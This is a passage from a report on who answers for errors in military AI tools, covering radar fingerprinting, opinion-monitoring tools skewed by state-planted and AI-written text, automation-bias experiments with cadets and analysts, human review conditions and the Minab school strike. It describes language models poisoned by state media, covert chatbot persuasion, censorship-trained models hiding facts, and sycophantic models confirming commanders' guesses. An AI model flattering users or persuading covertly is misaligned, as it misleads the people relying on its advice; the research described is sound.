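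A vendor can know which receivers, recording sessions and simulators its training data came from, though it cannot be expected to know about a secret change to an enemy radar. Researchers have warned for years that models may learn features of these sources instead of features of the transmitter. A vendor that never tested its model on a new receiver could therefore have foreseen a failure on one, even if it could not have predicted which radar the model would misidentify. An armed force that changes the receivers after delivery without telling the vendor takes on much of the responsibility.

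Once a recording arrives, the reprogramming unit is in the best position to know that the library is wrong. Its engineers also decide which changes are too small to justify an update, and an investigator can review those decisions only if the engineers wrote down their reasons.

The operator has the least time and usually the least information. A tool that must choose from a fixed list of radars will mislabel a new one as a radar it already lists, while a tool that can label a signal "unknown" gives the crew a reason for caution. However, the system in *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* still had trouble rejecting unknown transmitters on some difficult combinations of receivers. It would be unfair to blame a crew for trusting a high-confidence label with only seconds to decide. The crew can still be expected to check the date of its radar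 library before take-off and to report afterwards any signal that did not behave like the radar shown on the screen.

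## Information operations tools and polluted text

Information operations tools estimate what people think from posts and articles that anyone can write, including governments and other AI systems. This makes a false reading easy to cause. It is also hard to disprove, whereas engineers can often eventually establish which radar sent a pulse.

### What the tools recommend

Suppose a rumour spreads in a town near an overseas base that the base's fuel has leaked into the drinking water. A monitoring tool collects posts and news articles, groups those that make similar claims, and labels each as friendly, neutral or hostile. It can then advise the base's staff on four matters:

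- which narratives are spreading, for instance that the leak story has risen from 2 to 9 percent of local posts in a week;
- which accounts act together, based on signs such as identical wording within minutes;
- how an audience will react, such as whether a denial would calm people or draw attention to the rumour;
- whether to respond, and how soon.

The advice about accounts is the easiest to check because the platform's login records can confirm or refute it. The forecast is the hardest because the base can observe only the reaction to the response it chose.

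*SETAF-AF public affairs experiment with emerging technology to shape the information environment* (Chase, 2025) describes a US Army public affairs office in Vicenza, Italy, that is trying out Maven alongside other AI tools to get alerts in close to real time. US Special Operations Command, whose forces include psychological operations units, has wanted similar tools for years. Its commander said in 2022 that it was working hard on sentiment analysis, software that estimates whether a text expresses approval or hostility, according to Defense One's *Special Operators Want AI to Help Discern Public Opinion* (2022). *Leveraging Social Media Intelligence and Open-Source Intelligence for AI-Driven Predictive Analytics* (Troublefield and Lovera, 2026) discusses forecasting narratives from social media.

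China's military probably has comparable tools. Recorded Future thinks the People's Liberation Army probably uses DeepSeek's models for intelligence, mainly because a defence contractor, which has a reason to exaggerate, claims to have supplied one for analysing public sources. Chinese military and civilian researchers who adapted one of Meta's models for the same purpose in 2024 warned that existing language models invented too much for analysts to use them directly.

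### People and languages missing from the data

A monitoring tool covers only people who post on platforms that allow it access. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which showed what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. After such a change, a tool may keep producing the same daily chart from a smaller and different set of posts.

A platform's users also change. Suppose 30 percent of younger residents and 60 percent of older ones distrust the base. If half the users of a local platform are young, the tool will measure 45 percent distrust. If young people leave until they make up only a fifth of users, it will measure 54 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. An analyst could easily mistake this distribution shift for an effect of the rumour.

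Some languages have so little text online that a few newsrooms can supply much of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports how much state media appears in FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models. It defines state media as outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. These outlets supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian pages, but only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages. The figures cover outlets of all governments, including independent public broadcasters, so they do not measure Chinese or Belarusian propaganda. Still, they suggest that a model could learn official phrasing as the normal way to write Uyghur and then misjudge how angry the writer of an ordinary complaint is.

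Among English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the steep rise after 2024 mainly to independent publishers blocking the programs that copy web pages. They applied the 2025 ratings of government control to every year, but the 2022 ratings give a similar rise, from 33 to 82 percent. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19 percent of English pages by 2025, so the effect is probably much smaller in English than in Uyghur.

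### Text that governments plant

A government can influence a model it has no access to by filling the web with text that developers later collect. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens in China. The researchers searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for long passages shared with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64 percent of its Chinese-language documents, and in up to 24 percent of those that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still miss most of the copied text.

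To test the effect, they gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, extra training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics had a weaker effect. In a blind comparison of commercial models' answers to the same questions, nine annotators judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3 percent of cases, Waight and colleagues report on the study's website. They accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, since each result could have a more innocent explanation. Messing, one of the team, repeated several of the tests on newer models and found the main results held.

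An analyst who uses one model to summarise Chinese and English posts might therefore find a difference in opinion that comes from the model rather than the posts. The size of this error is unknown because the researchers asked the models political questions and did not have them label other people's posts.

Developers can filter polluted text out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda, partly because Russian law suppresses other views on some topics and leaves the web one-sided. Filtering makes sense for a general assistant, but a monitoring tool has to recognise propaganda, so its developer would do better to keep the text and label its source.

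Planted text can also reach a model as live data. When Li and colleagues had models consult a country's state media before answering questions about territorial disputes, the answers shifted towards that country's claims. English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect. The integrator can correct this fault by changing the list of sources.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test using 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. In July, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six popular chatbots with web access two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion.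 AI summaries on search pages did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed more than half the time.

Chatbots did worse in an earlier NewsGuard test, repeating claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, 33.5 percent of the time and debunking them 48.2 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. The two tests used different stories and scoring, so comparing their results does not show how much chatbots have improved. The 2026 test was also entirely in English and covered only stories NewsGuard had already fact-checked. A rumour about one town's water may have no correction online, and NPR cites research in which AI tools made more mistakes when reliable sources were scarce.

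### AI-written text that counts as opinion

Machine-written text can distort a reading even if no government planted it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 24 percent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 32.8 percent for pages only in English and 17 percent for pages with no English.

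They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran software that detects AI text. Because detectors make mistakes, they corrected the counts. The basic relationship is:

flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true share of AI pages, s is the share of AI pages the detector catches, and f is the share of human pages it wrongly flags. The team estimated f from pages older than 2022, when AI text was rare, and s from collections of text of known origin. Outside English, their main detector caught only 36.3 percent of AI text. At that detection rate, if f were 5 percent, a true share of 17 percent would appear as about 10 percent.

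False alarms are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to delete AI text. The same detector wrongly flagged 28.5 percent of older pages that mixed English with another language. In a bilingual town, a monitoring tool that removed everything it flagged could delete posts by more than a quarter of the people who wrote their own.

The study excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters, so it provides little evidence about short social media posts. AI-written text can also express a real opinion, as when a resident asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint. The estimate of public opinion becomes inaccurate when software counts one person's view hundreds of times. Suppose residents write 900 posts about the water and 180 of them, or 20 percent, blame the base. If one person adds 300 automated posts that all blame it, the share doubles to 40 percent.

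### When a headquarters reads its own messages

An armed force can cause the same error itself. The base might use AI to write reassuring messages about the water, and an allied headquarters might translate and repost them. Local websites might then rewrite some of them, removing any sign of who wrote them. The monitoring tool would collect all the messages and count them as residents' views.

Suppose 30 percent of residents' posts express trust in the base. If the staff's own messages, which all express trust, make up 10 percent of the data, the tool will measure 37 percent trust. If they make up 40 percent, it will measure 58 percent. The staff may conclude that the messages are working and send more, which raises the figure again. If a developer later trains a new version of the tool on these labels, that is another case of recursive training, which can lead to model collapse.

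The loop can also produce false alarms. A rebuttal has to mention the leak, so a tool that counts mentions will register each denial as further spread of the story and recommend another denial.

Nobody has publicly documented this loop in a military tool, but the conditions for it are developing. The Intercept (2025) reviewed a Special Operations Command document that sought machine-learning software to create and distribute propaganda overseas. The document was a wish list for the next five to seven years, so it does not show that the command has the software. If the command acquired it, the same organisation could be both writing messages and measuring public sentiment.

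The office that sends the messages is the obvious one to prevent the error. It could give the monitoring team a list of everything it has published, including the dates and accounts, and ask allies to do the same. Exact matching would miss rewritten copies, so the team would also need to search for close paraphrases. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because the analysts who measure opinion may not have clearance to know that covert messages exist.

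### The argument about Chinese censorship

The April 2026 opinion article in C4ISRNET mentioned earlier, which links censorship to model collapse, is by the retired US Army colonel Joe Buccino. His argument runs as follows:

1. Chinese censorship removes dissent and independent reporting from the text that Chinese models learn from.
2. Chinese companies also publish large amounts of AI-written text, and without independent reporting to counter it, model collapse sets in faster.
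3. Chinese officials who rely on these models will therefore make worse decisions, for instance about the effects of sanctions.

Buccino offers no measurements, but other researchers have tested parts of this. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the other five refused less than 3 percent. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models. The gap in refusals was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology probably does not explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove regulation is the cause.

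Buccino's claim that Chinese training data contains no criticism of the government is doubtful. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that Chinese models which usually give false answers about topics such as the Tiananmen protests sometimes answer correctly. These models must have learned the facts before later training taught them not to state them. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reports one case in which a model was more accurate than the one it was distilled from. A DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it acknowledged the detentions.

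Censorship also seems to interfere little with everyday work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models to answer financial questions, or 0.08 percent. Several involved the drinks company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. A tool that monitors political narratives would handle such text far more often than a financial analyst does.

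The evidence therefore supports the claim that Chinese models are often unreliable on subjects their government considers sensitive, which is narrower than Buccino's claim. No study cited here shows that censorship makes them worse with each generation. The work by Waight and colleagues on state text suggests that American models have the problem too.

### Measuring whether a message changed minds

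Estimates of what a population believes are hard to verify because nobody can observe beliefs directly. Surveys can check an estimate, but they take time, and people under occupation or a repressive government may not tell a stranger what they think. Behaviour is also ambiguous, since residents may buy bottled water because they believe the rumour or because they are being careful. AI adds to the doubt about online evidence. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of Special Operations Command, said in August that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

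Knowing what people believe still does not show what changed their minds. For that, researchers need a similar group that did not get the message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, set up such a comparison with 3,160 registered voters in three US states. Everyone used a specially built chatbot for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three groups for eight more weeks:

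- One group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- A second group used an ordinary chatbot.
- A third group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect, although a broader measure of attitudes showed a small change. Forty percent of the covert group never saw the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the argument saw it more often but were no more persuaded.

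A tool that forecasts an audience's reaction could be badly wrong if its developer relied on the wrong kind of experiment. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that language models persuaded better than standard campaign advertisements. Such experiments measure the effect of a persuasive conversation once it takes place, but not how often such conversations happen. A count of hostile posts has a similar weakness, because it measures how much text exists but not how many residents saw or believed it.

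The experiment is a limited guide to military messaging. The participants were Americans paid to use a chatbot, and they knew they were in a study. The topic was not very prominent, and the covert chatbot was deliberately restrained. People in a frightened town might respond quite differently to a message about their water.

A headquarters can also check a 21-point shift in opinion much more easily than a 1-point shift. If it surveys 1,000 people before a campaign and another 1,000 afterwards, a 21-point change would be obvious, but chance alone can easily produce a difference of four points. To detect a 1-point change reliably, each survey would need about 39,000 people. Almost no customer could therefore test a vendor's claim that its tool detected a shift of one or two points in local opinion.

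### Who could detect a false reading

The platform has the best evidence about fake or coordinated accounts, but it usually has no contract with the armed force and may have legal reasons not to share user data. The developer can test the tool separately in each language and compare its labels with those of fluent speakers who know the area. The integrator decides whether the screen shows a count of posts or of people. If it shows "40 percent hostile" but not that a quarter of the posts came from one source, the operator is unlikely to notice the problem.

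Operators who speak the language can read a sample of the posts behind an alert. In the leak example, they might notice the same sentence in 50 posts, or recognise the base's own wording. An operator who depends on a language model for translation and summary cannot check the output independently, and some models tend to confirm what the user already suspects. Commanders can ask for evidence from outside the feed, such as a survey, calls to the town hall or reports from staff who live nearby. They can also ask how much of the data came from their own side.

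The wrong belief can do harm well before anyone fires a weapon. Suppose the fuel really did leak, and the tool labels residents' complaints as a coordinated foreign campaign. The base might deny the leak and leave the pipe unrepaired. Residents would not know that software had classified them as hostile, so they could not challenge the label. Those who fell ill might have a legal claim over the contaminated water, but they would struggle to bring a claim over the false label.

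Accountability for the reading would therefore mostly mean explaining and correcting it. The commander would have to explain why the staff believed the tool, and the vendor would have to explain what it knew about the tool's accuracy in that language. The office that sent the reassuring messages would have to disclose them to the analysts. By then, other headquarters may have copied the figure into their own briefings, where it would look like independent confirmation. The headquarters that first circulated the figure is the one that can tell them to remove it.

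## Whether operators and commanders can catch a bad recommendation

It is unfair to blame an operator or commander for approving a bad recommendation they had no reasonable chance of catching, because their approval was a formality. Bode (2025) warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that the human in the loop can be "ornamental", reassuring everyone without affecting the decision.

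Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An analyst commits an error of commission by accepting a false alert and disconnecting a healthy server, and an error of omission by missing an intrusion because the tool raised no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

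### Experiments with the public and with cadets

The best-known experiment on automation bias in a military task is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). In 2022, they gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. In most rounds, participants then received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

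In Horowitz and Kahn's study of 9,000 people, those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew most. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to check the AI's advice for themselves. Across all of these rounds, including those where the advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent and the comparison group in 9 percent. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the comparison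 group about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because they counted anyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice. The cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, about as many as all their easy rounds with AI advice, so it apparently includes rounds in which the advice matched their first answer.

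Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but the description did not predict accuracy here because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random. A vendor who exaggerates its testing might therefore mislead trained officers more than untrained civilians.

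The cadets may have done better because of their training, how West Point selects them, or their greater skill at the task. They averaged 77 percent in the practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Soldiers who distrust the machine

Other military experiments have found little or no automation bias. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 Australian officer cadets in 2024. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to fire at a person approaching friendly troops. Some clips carried labels like those of an AI vision system, and some labels were wrong.

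Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. The cadets could see the person for themselves, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. That warning may have made them less likely to be misled by incorrect labels, but also less likely to benefit from correct ones. In one series of clips, cadets made far more mistakes when the person held a camera than when he held a rifle, and a correct label did not noticeably help. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

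*Black Box Warfare*, published in July 2026, is a much larger study. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments using a close replica of a real targeting tool. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the tool. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

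This finding seriously challenges the common claim that soldiers will approve whatever the software recommends. But soldiers can be less willing to approve strikes without being able to spot the wrong ones. For example, a reviewer who refuses one in ten recommendations at random will stop some bad strikes and many sound ones without identifying any errors. Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

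### Security analysts and their tools

*ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a cyber defence test that is closer to everyday analytical work. Participants judged intrusion alerts with and without AI help. They were right 65.4 percent of the time unaided and 86.5 percent with a single round of AI advice. With that advice, they took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187.

Participants did no better with a version that gave advice in several steps than they did unaided. They felt they were dealing with two versions of the tool, one showing all the evidence and another showing only the most relevant parts. The hardest cases were false positives, in which harmless activity looked like an attack. Participants got none of these right when unaided or when using the version with several steps, but got 53.8 percent right with a single round of advice. The study was small and some participants lacked expertise,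 but it suggests that how an integrator presents advice can matter as much as whether the analyst gets any.

Analysts' approval is also poor evidence that a tool is accurate. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) followed security analysts who used an AI assistant in their daily work. The researchers did not treat the analysts as independent judges of the assistant's accuracy, because its reasoning had influenced them. They suggest hiring outside analysts to redo some of the cases. An armed force that counts accepted alerts as correct ignores the tool's influence on the people who accept them.

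The effort required to disagree also affects whether people correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. An integrator who lets operators accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written justification to reject it makes errors more likely to go uncorrected.

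### What laboratory tasks can and cannot show

Experiments can show that a label, a display or a warning caused a change in behaviour, because researchers decide at random who sees which advice. They are much less reliable for estimating how many errors an analyst will catch in wartime.

About half of the advice in the West Point experiment was wrong. A working tool might be wrong only once in several hundred recommendations, which makes it far harder for operators to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. This suggests that operators may miss a hidden data fault in a tool that is usually right.

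Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which is a safeguard. Asking people to decide first is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which make users think before they accept a suggestion, and these methods reduce over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). An analyst whose screen already shows "likely intrusion" lacks this protection. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which are the main danger when a malware detector stops recognising new attacks.

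A professional may, however, be better placed to catch a bad recommendation than a student who earns a small course bonus for a 12-minute survey. The professional may know the network well, have colleagues to consult and take the decision more seriously. The results therefore cannot show whether a particular analyst should have caught a particular error.

### Measuring a person's causal share

If operators nearly always follow the advice, one may ask how much they contribute to the decision at all. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure this for a choice between two actions:

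Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the person's action and Y is the system's advice. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Entropy is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over the possible outcomes, where p is each outcome's probability. H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the advice is known. The ratio H(X|Y)/H(X) is 0 if the advice completely determines the action and 1 if the person acts independently of it.

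**Worked example.** An imagined tool recommends "disconnect" in half of all cases and "leave connected" in the other half. The operator departs from each kind of advice 5 percent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is:

H(X|Y) = −0.95 × log₂(0.95) − 0.05 × log₂(0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

The operator's actions are still evenly split, so H(X) is one bit and the operator's share is about 29 percent. If the operator departed from the advice only 1 percent of the time, the share would be about 8 percent.

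Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played factory inspectors accepting or rejecting rectangles on a screen. Defective rectangles tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how a system had classified each one. Half the students did an easy version of the task and half did a hard one, and every student worked with both a weak and a strong system. The weak system caught 69 percent of defects and wrongly flagged 31 percent of good items, while the strong one caught 87 percent and wrongly flagged 13 percent.

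The formula gives the theoretical share for someone who makes the best possible use of the system. The measured share comes from what the students did.

| Student's own ability | System | Theoretical share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap arose when weak students used the strong system. They relied far too much on their own judgement and would have scored better by simply following the light. They showed this algorithm aversion even though they learned after every item whether they had been right. Military analysts rarely get such prompt feedback, so they may judge a tool's reliability even less well.

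The researchers also asked the students how much they had relied on the system and how much it had contributed. Their ratings correlated strongly with the theoretical shares. People can apparently sense when they are adding little, so investigators have good reason to ask operators whether their review made any difference.

### Why a causal share is not a moral share

Suppose one operator rejects exactly the 5 percent of recommendations that are wrong, and another rejects 5 percent at random. If their rejections are spread evenly between the two kinds of advice, both have a causal share of 29 percent, but only the first reliably catches errors. A third operator investigates every alert and always agrees, because the tool happens to be right each time. This operator has a share of zero, as does a colleague who clicks "accept" without reading. If the tool then made a mistake, the careful operator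 would probably catch it, and the careless one would deserve blame for missing it.

The measure also averages over many decisions, so it cannot show who caused a particular wrong order. Part of the remaining share may belong to the official who allowed thirty seconds per alert rather than to the vendor, but the formula does not include that official.

Douer and Meyer's work is still useful as a warning. They conclude that people will have little causal responsibility when a system's abilities greatly exceed their own, even if they have a major formal role. If an armed force finds that its reviewers have almost no influence on outcomes, it cannot treat their approval as its main protection against a faulty model.

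### What weakens checking

Time pressure is the most obvious problem, because it strengthens automation bias. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a traditional process that finds a hundred legitimate targets a year with an AI system that produces fifty a day. The pressure can also come from outside the software. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to approve suggestions from Israel's Lavender system were probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used the system to the confidence levels its commanders accepted, which would mean that its errors resulted more from policy than from analysts rushing.

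A long crisis may be harder to supervise than a short one. In crises simulated by Drinkall, language models' average score for tolerating civilian harm rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in later ones. A reviewer who found the early suggestions acceptable might relax just as the suggestions became worse.

Recommendations are harder to check without confidence figures because the reviewer cannot tell which ones most need attention. If the screen shows only "likely intrusion", an alert that the model rates at 51 percent looks the same as one it rates at 99 percent. A figure helps only if it is accurate, meaning that about 70 of every 100 alerts rated at 70 percent are real. *ContextBuddy* suggests presenting confidence as a frequency, which earlier research found helps people judge how much to trust a system. A figure that was accurate before the enemy changed its methods may be worse than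 no figure afterwards.

A careful check can be worthless if it relies on the same data as the recommendation. An analyst who follows procedure and checks the network-defence tool's advice against the outdated equipment list behind it will find the same wrong entry. If two sources are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1 percent of cases, but if both copy the same list, that rises to 10 percent. The target review before the US strike on a school in Minab raises a similar question.

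Language models add the problem of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers adjust these models using people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the model too flattering. A commander who asks a model for evidence that a particular group is behind an attack may get a persuasive case for a mistaken guess. If the commander treats the answer as independent advice, the guess will seem confirmed.

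The danger in military use is inferred from civilian models, but the inference is reasonable, especially in headquarters where subordinates already avoid giving bad news. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that language models advise on very different subjects in the same voice. Users without a procedure for checking a particular subject therefore have few ways to judge the advice. Staff can reduce the risk by wording the question neutrally, without revealing the commander's view, and by asking for the best evidence against the answer.

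### The September 2026 hearing and proposals in Congress

Witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The notice for what appears to be the same hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, but none from a vendor or a military command.

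Their warning is compatible with the Israeli experiment, because soldiers may distrust a machine and still be unable to check its advice if recommendations arrive faster than they can investigate them. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* similarly argues that human judgement risks becoming procedural when people struggle to question advice at the pace it arrives.

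*Hands on the Trigger* (April 2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends a law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Five seconds might prevent an automatic click, but it would not be enough time to consult another source. Participants in the *ContextBuddy* study needed more than two minutes for an alert even with AI help.

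Three House members from both parties introduced a bill in July, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), would for five years require a commander or operator to verify each target using a secondary source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". This is better than requiring only approval, and it would add a specific check to the existing legal duty to verify targets. But an outdated list that a clerk typed by hand would apparently meet the requirement, even if the AI system had used the same list. The bill would work better if it required the second source to be independent of the first. It also covers only the use of force, so it would not apply to a routine network alert or an estimate of public opinion.

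### Conditions for effective human review

Researchers broadly agree that the right measures can improve the checking of AI recommendations. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines failures involving Tesla cars, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences, and recommends changes to training, design and procedures. Training alone is unlikely to be enough, since it cannot give an analyst a second data source or more time.

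*Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the answer was much easier than solving the problem alone. An analyst can't check an explanation such as "unusual behaviour detected", but can check "This server contacted an unknown address at 02:14" by opening the log entry. In the Israeli experiment, more detail made people more willing to accept the tool's advice, which helps only if the advice is sound.

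Some armed forces may want a second AI model to check the first one's recommendations. Like a human reviewer, the second model might rely too heavily on another system's assurances. *Trusting the Tool* tests for this problem in language models that audit software.

The evidence suggests five conditions for a review that deserves the name.

| Condition | How to find out whether it holds | Who mainly controls it |
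|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has independent information | Trace the advice and the check back to their original records | Data owner and integrator |
| The reviewer has enough time | Time a proper check and compare it with the time allowed | Armed force |
| The reviewer knows how often the tool is wrong | Look for a recent test on this task and in this place | Vendor and armed force |
| The reviewer can refuse | Look at how often people refuse and how superiors respond | Commander |
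| The reviewer learns from results | Ask whether analysts hear which past alerts were wrong | Armed force |

The operator controls none of these, although an operator who has all five and still ignores a clear contradiction has little excuse. A commander has more control, and can slow the pace, demand a second source or ask staff to record their own assessment before reading the tool's advice. Recording an assessment first would be impractical for a thousand alerts a day but manageable for the few decisions that could kill someone.

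An armed force can also test its reviewers by planting errors in an exercise, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Suppose a unit reviews 200 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. If its analysts catch 16 and reject only a few of the sound ones, their approval is some evidence that a recommendation is sound. If they catch two, their approval is close to a formality, and if they catch all 20 by rejecting nearly everything, the tool is useless to them. The planted errors should include faults in the data as well as obvious mistakes, and be rare enough that analysts do not expect one on every screen. Without such a test, an armed force has little basis for telling an inquiry that any competent analyst would have caught the error.

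## What the Minab school strike shows about tracing a data error

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Most of the earlier examples in this report involve defensive or analytical uses, but this strike is relevant because the dispute over who should answer for outdated data in an AI-supported system is unusually well documented.

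Satellite images, video footage, officials' accounts and a United Nations inquiry all indicate that the United States fired the missiles and that the building was a working school. The Pentagon has not published its own findings, so most of what the public knows about the causes comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### How a school stayed on a target list

The school's site was originally part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and it shares a block with buildings that the Guards' navy still uses, according to The New York Times (2026). Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises Bloomberg's investigation of the site's later history. By 2017, walls and separate entrances apparently cut the school off from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football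 pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. These facts are the firmest part of the record because outsiders can check them.

US databases continued to list the site as military. In 2019, an American intelligence analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database planners use to develop targets. The note never reached the people who planned the strike. Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody updated the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times article. Torpey credits the story of the note to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times article apparently draws on Bloomberg's reporting too, since the questions to the agency in charge of the database came from Bloomberg. The two versions probably rely on the same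 unnamed sources, so they do not confirm each other.

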